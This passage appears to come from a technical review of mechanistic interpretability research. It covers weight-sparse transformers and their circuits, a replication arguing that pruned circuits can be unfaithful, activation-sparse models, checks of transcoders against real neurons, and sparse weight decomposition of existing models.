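The small networks lack much of what makes tracing difficult. The networks studied by Nanda and colleagues and by Gross and colleagues have no normalisation, and those studied by Gross and colleagues also have no MLP neurons. Most neurons in the addition network work at a single frequency, whereas many neurons in language models are polysemantic. Each model in *InterpBench* performs one task and has too few features to show superposition. Small language models trained to be sparse are an intermediate case, because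 they process real text through far fewer connections than usual.

Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find the circuits in their models, it won't find accurate ones in the most advanced language models. This seems reasonable for failures caused by the method itself, but the small gradients that may have affected EAP could be specific to how they trained their models. A method that succeeds on small networks may also still fail on large language models.

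Language models also seem to vary in the solutions they learn. All ten training runs of Pythia-410M learned subject-verb agreement, but their most important attention heads differed. The runs could still share an algorithm, since different heads can carry out the same one. Matching neurons wouldn't settle the question either, because they could carry out different algorithms. To tell whether the algorithms differ, researchers would have to compare what the circuits compute in each run as well as which parts they contain.

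## Transformers trained with few connections, and the dispute over their circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build language models whose circuits are easier to follow. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

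### One weight in a thousand

The models are similar to GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

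Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many units. The coordinates also have a meaning that they lack in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues can therefore treat single coordinates, which they call residual channels, as units of a circuit alongside neurons.

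Having fewer nonzero weights makes a model's predictions worse but its circuits smaller. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives better predictions and smaller circuits. When *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, its abstract still called it a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

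### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it chooses a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch that is either on or off for all prompts and token positions. A node can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. Switching a node off mean-ablates it, using its average over the training data. The search looks for the switch settings that minimise

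$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

where the task loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the search favours small circuits. A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so the backward pass replaces it with a smooth curve. For most results, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

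On average, these circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits from a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The learned switches produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores. Those scores rate each node separately, while the learned switches can select nodes that work well together, including some that do so only because the other nodes are off.

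### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The clearest circuit, for quotation marks, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The string opens with one of two tokens, `("` or `('`. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to it. One is positive for both tokens, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for the double quotation mark and negative for the single one, so it distinguishes the two.

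A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is constant. The head therefore attends to an opening quotation mark wherever it is, and copies its type to the position where the string has to close. For example, if the attention score is 5 for the opening token and 0 for each of 20 other tokens, the head puts 88 percent of its attention on the opening token. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

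This is a complete neuron chain, with every weight accounted for. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found such a circuit from the weights alone. The head's output keeps its meaning on ordinary training text, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example, though, and not all the nodes are as clear.

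### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model closes a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. An attention head in layer 2 has a value channel that detects opening brackets. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all tokens and computes an average:

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $v_j$ is high for an opening bracket. A head in layer 4 turns this signal into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an attention sink, a fixed option that adds nothing to the stream. If the depth signal is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink. If the signal is high enough, the attention moves to the tokens, and the head writes a value that favours `]]`.

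An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose $v_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens but still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the model misclassifies it as flat.

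Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the unpruned model, which closed long nested lists with a single bracket. They also put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list with two brackets. These are some of the best results in the study, because the researchers used the circuit to correctly predict the unpruned model's mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models, though a dense model could fail for a different reason.

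The bracket circuit is more complicated than a short description suggests. Its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts for the task.

They also simplified it by hand. Attention layer 3 writes to the same depth channel as layer 2 and seems only to amplify the signal, so they removed it and scaled up layer 2's output. They acknowledge that this kind of change can conceal superposition. To check, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a fixed multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant, across ordinary training text. The model's loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Layer 3 is therefore mostly, but not entirely, redundant on this channel.

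The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and copies the type. Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partly interpretable.

### Cost and remaining gaps

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the scattered zeros in sparse models break up these blocks. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore rule out using the method to train interpretable frontier models or to explain an existing frontier model completely.

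Some nodes in the more complex circuits still have several functions. Others carry information in both whether and how strongly they activate. One node in the bracket circuit has a different activation level for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing either. For some tasks, activations with the same supposed meaning aren't interchangeable. In early results, getting a circuit to work was also much harder when the nodes outside it took values from ordinary text instead of their averages.

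Gao and colleagues argue that the difference isn't too serious, because unusual combinations of averages should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. They also prefer averages to values from a paired prompt. In one version of the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would leave the name unchanged. The search could then omit the part of the circuit that copies the name and still get a good score.

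### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a set of bridges to an existing dense model. Before each attention or MLP block, one map translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction.

Training requires the translations to be accurate and to work in hybrid runs. In some of these runs, the dense model processes the first few blocks, a bridge translates the result and the sparse model finishes. In the others, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both types should give nearly the same output as the dense model alone. A model with four layers has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose which model supplies each block, but training covers only the runs that switch models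 once.

The bridges let researchers change a single channel in the sparse model and apply the translated change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues first tested the channel that records the type of quotation mark. On a double-quoted string, they moved it towards its value for a single-quoted string, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. They then tried a channel for lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True". Changing it on the line "return True" made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

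These experiments show that the sparse model can reveal useful directions in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer along the same chain. A direction can control an answer regardless of which units normally write to that direction. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### A replication that questions the pruning

In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reported a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 weight in 64 and 1 in 500 was nonzero. The tasks used English instead of Python:

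- choosing "he" or "she" after "when leo ran to the beach,"
- choosing "him" or "her" after "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", a simplified version of the indirect-object task
- deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held. At the same task loss, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

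Drori then compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from, and found four kinds of mismatch.

Drori replaced the task with a nonsense version in which the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for something the model never learned to do. The number of possible circuits helps explain this. Even with only 10,000 nodes to choose from, there are about $10^{87}$ sets of 30, and the search uses gradients to look for one that gives the required output. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore not enough to show that the model performs the task that way.

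The pruned circuit for "he" and "she" leaves out a step that the full model relies on. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and weakly to everything else. In the full model, equal attention would also bring in whatever the head reads from the other words.

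A node can behave differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. This could happen if pruning removed an input that contributed the same amount on every name. Activations of 1 for male names and 0 for female names would become 0 and −1, and the node would still distinguish the two. Other changes are more serious. In one circuit, a node's activation at the last word depends on the gender of the first person named, but in the full model it doesn't. Another node identifies questions only after pruning. Labels based on these two nodes' activations in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

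**Different behaviour on new prompts.** In the task with two names, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89 percent of the opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and analysed the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the circuits almost always failed on same-gender prompts because they used only the second name.

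The prompts in this last test could not distinguish the two rules, so a more varied set might have prevented the failure. But the search is meant to find the rule that the model uses, and here the result often depended on the random start. Rai and colleagues had also found circuits that failed on variants of their task, though the model itself might have used a different mechanism for each variant. That explanation fits Drori's result less well, because the search produced circuits with opposite behaviour from the same model and the same prompts.

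### How normalisation can hide missing parts

Pruning can also exploit the final normalisation, as some self-repair does. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10. If normalisation divides by 40, the result is 0.25. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 1 in that direction, but it has also lost most of the other contributions to the stream, so the divisor may fall to 4. The result is again 0.25, and the circuit seems to explain the full model's result with a tenth of the relevant nodes.

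Drori found that the stream was indeed smaller in the pruned models. Circuits that had to use the full model's divisors needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. With the divisor of 40 in the example, the two nodes would produce only 0.025.

On same-gender prompts, fixing the divisors improved the circuits from a model with a 3,072-dimensional stream but worsened those from a model with a 1,024-dimensional stream. This surprised Drori, who suggests it may be partly due to luck, since all 100 runs for each model used the same search settings.

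### What the criticism applies to

Drori faults the pruning method, not sparse training, which may still produce models that are easier to understand. One important difference from the experiments of Gao and colleagues is that Drori set the excluded nodes to zero instead of their averages. Zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss in nearly every comparison. Drori later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she".

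The results therefore don't show that the original circuits are wrong. There is good evidence for the bracket circuit, because it predicted errors that the unpruned model made. Most of the other circuits from the 20 tasks have had no comparable test, and the evidence that they are small comes from the same kind of search. We would need to run Drori's tests with mean ablation on the Python models to know how far the problem extends.

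Finding a better measure may be difficult. Drori tried ablating each node separately, then counted how many of the 20 nodes with the largest effects were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, so they may only have kept the other activations in their normal range. Whether a circuit should include such nodes is debatable.

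One reader of the post, who had run similar experiments, was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. The same reader found the examples of changed attention patterns and node roles very clear. Another reader had seen similar problems when pruning graphs from parameter decomposition and suspected that recent work on neurons might have them too, but hadn't checked. This reader recommended the random or adversarial ablation described earlier, with the adversary required to choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts so that it can't exploit random noise on each prompt separately.

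A third reader compared the search to looking through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw. The reader argued that finding one doesn't prove we can learn nothing about a real screw's purpose from its shape. The reader also thought that the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small networks that can learn well, already explained such findings. Drori replied that those small networks still need training. In the studies the post cited, choosing parts of a random network was enough for good performance on image tasks, without training the weights. The third reader conceded the point.

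Attribution methods may be less vulnerable because they score each unit on the full model and don't search directly for a set of units with a low loss. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for this reason but says someone should check this.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by interpreting the sparse weights without pruning the model for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that most circuit research explains components only on the prompts for one behaviour. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper with almost the same opening, tests whether language models can automatically explain single weights across all the training text. An explanation that holds across that text can't depend on a circuit's other nodes being switched off.

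### Few active neurons instead of few weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) used a different method to make neurons easier to interpret. Its model has ordinary dense weights, but only a few neurons can be active at once. Each of the five layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and at every token position the layer keeps the 8 highest activations and sets the rest to zero. The model was trained on *TinyStories*, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

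Its neurons are much easier to describe than those of a dense model. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to judge which of 20 new passages activated each neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. A dense model with equally many neurons reached 66.7 percent, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the improvement.

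Sparsity also cost less than one might expect. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $K$ is the number of neurons that stay active in each layer and $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the size of the stream. According to this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. All the models were small, so it is uncertain whether this holds at larger sizes.

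### Twelve neurons for a prediction

The model gives "eat" a 98 percent probability of following "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues ranked the model's neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserved it when they zeroed all the others. Eleven neurons kept 96 percent of the original probability. Some respond to words such as "something", one represents hunger, and later ones promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely.

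They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95 percent of the original probability, and the median was 12. Removing the circuits gave less consistent results. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the model still kept 91 percent of the original probability. Even with 20 neurons in each circuit, removal reduced the probability to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16 cases. The small circuits can thus produce the answers, but the model can sometimes produce them without those circuits.

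For comparison, ablating 11 random neurons had almost no effect on "eat". This is a weak control, because at most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active at any one position. A ten-token prompt therefore activates at most 400 different neurons, so a random set of 11 will usually contain no active ones. Choosing random neurons from the active ones would be more informative.

Korznikov and colleagues do not report any of Drori's four tests. Their search also looks for sets of neurons that give a chosen word a high probability when everything else is set to zero, so it might find a small circuit for a nonsense answer too. One could test this by searching for neurons that make the model continue the sentence about Jack with "table". Korznikov and colleagues don't compare the neurons' activations or the attention patterns in the circuit with those in the full model. Each circuit is for a single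 prompt, and they don't test it on new prompts.

The risk may be lower in this model because nearly every neuron is normally zero, which makes zero ablation less artificial than in a dense model. Still, a layer would not normally have fewer than eight active neurons almost everywhere. It may also help that the neurons' descriptions come from the full model on ordinary stories, not from the pruned circuit. However, the circuits include only MLP neurons, and all the attention heads keep running, so part of what produces the answer may lie outside the 12 neurons.

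### Checking transcoders against real neurons

The sparse model also provides a way to test learned features. Each MLP output is a sum of at most eight neurons' output vectors, the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to find. Korznikov and colleagues trained one of each on the middle layer, giving them the correct number of features and of features active at once. They then matched each real neuron's output vector to the most similar learned one.

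The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with other levels and types of sparsity. This supports using transcoders in attribution graphs, because predicting what a layer does seems to reveal its units better than compressing its output. But a similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the transcoder's features are only rough copies of the neurons, even when it has nearly the same form as the real layer. In an ordinary model, the right number of features is unknown, and there are no known correct features to compare the transcoder's with.

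They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192, to see how polysemantic neurons arise. For each dense neuron, they calculated its average activation when each sparse neuron was active, and treated these averages as shares of a total. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total for each dense neuron, and about 20 dense neurons accounted for the same share for each sparse one.

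One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one that promotes words for body parts after "own" and one that promotes time expressions after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. These results fit the theory of superposition.

The figure of 150 is inexact because several sparse neurons are normally active at the same time, so a dense neuron's average may include some that are merely active alongside the ones it represents. The figure also describes a layer deliberately compressed by a factor of eight, and the ratio in an ordinary language model is unknown.

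### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Sparse training requires a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, instead split each weight matrix of an existing model into two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}$$

Here $h$ is the matrix's input. A column of $A$ contains unit $i$'s input weights and a row of $B$ contains its output weights, and many of the weights in each are zero. For an MLP's output matrix, $h$ is the list of neuron activations, so each unit combines the activations of some of the neurons. If a unit has weights of 0.5 and 1 for two neurons with activations of 4 and 1, its own activation is 3. The method fits $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the original matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, with a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

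Yan and colleagues ranked the units by attribution and used mean ablation to test the circuits on new prompts. For single matrices in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits preserved the same share of the behaviour with fewer edges than circuits of transcoder features did. Fitting the two matrices took less than 1 percent as much text as training a transcoder to the same accuracy.

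In another test, they split all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated and the model's loss was 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. They also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, which reached a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. The circuits from the two models were about equally good on two tasks. On the indirect-object and docstring tasks, removing the weight-sparse model's circuits barely hurt its answers or even improved them, while removing the split model's circuits reduced its performance.

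The weight-sparse model in this comparison had about a third of its weights nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's models, and unlike them it had no restriction on activations. The result is therefore weak evidence about the Python circuits. The weights of the adjusted GPT-2 also no longer closely match the originals, so a circuit found in it may not exist in GPT-2 itself.

Counting edges can also be misleading. An exact decomposition of the MLP output matrix with dense factors gives each unit 3,840 edges, so sparse units start with an advantage. It also matters what the edges connect to. In a dense model, the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so a unit that writes to a few of them isn't necessarily simpler than one that writes to many.

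Yan and colleagues caution that their units aren't unique, because they can change with the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzero weights allowed. Their largest experiment replaced only one matrix of the 27-billion-parameter model, so the method has not yet produced a complete neuron chain in a model of that size.
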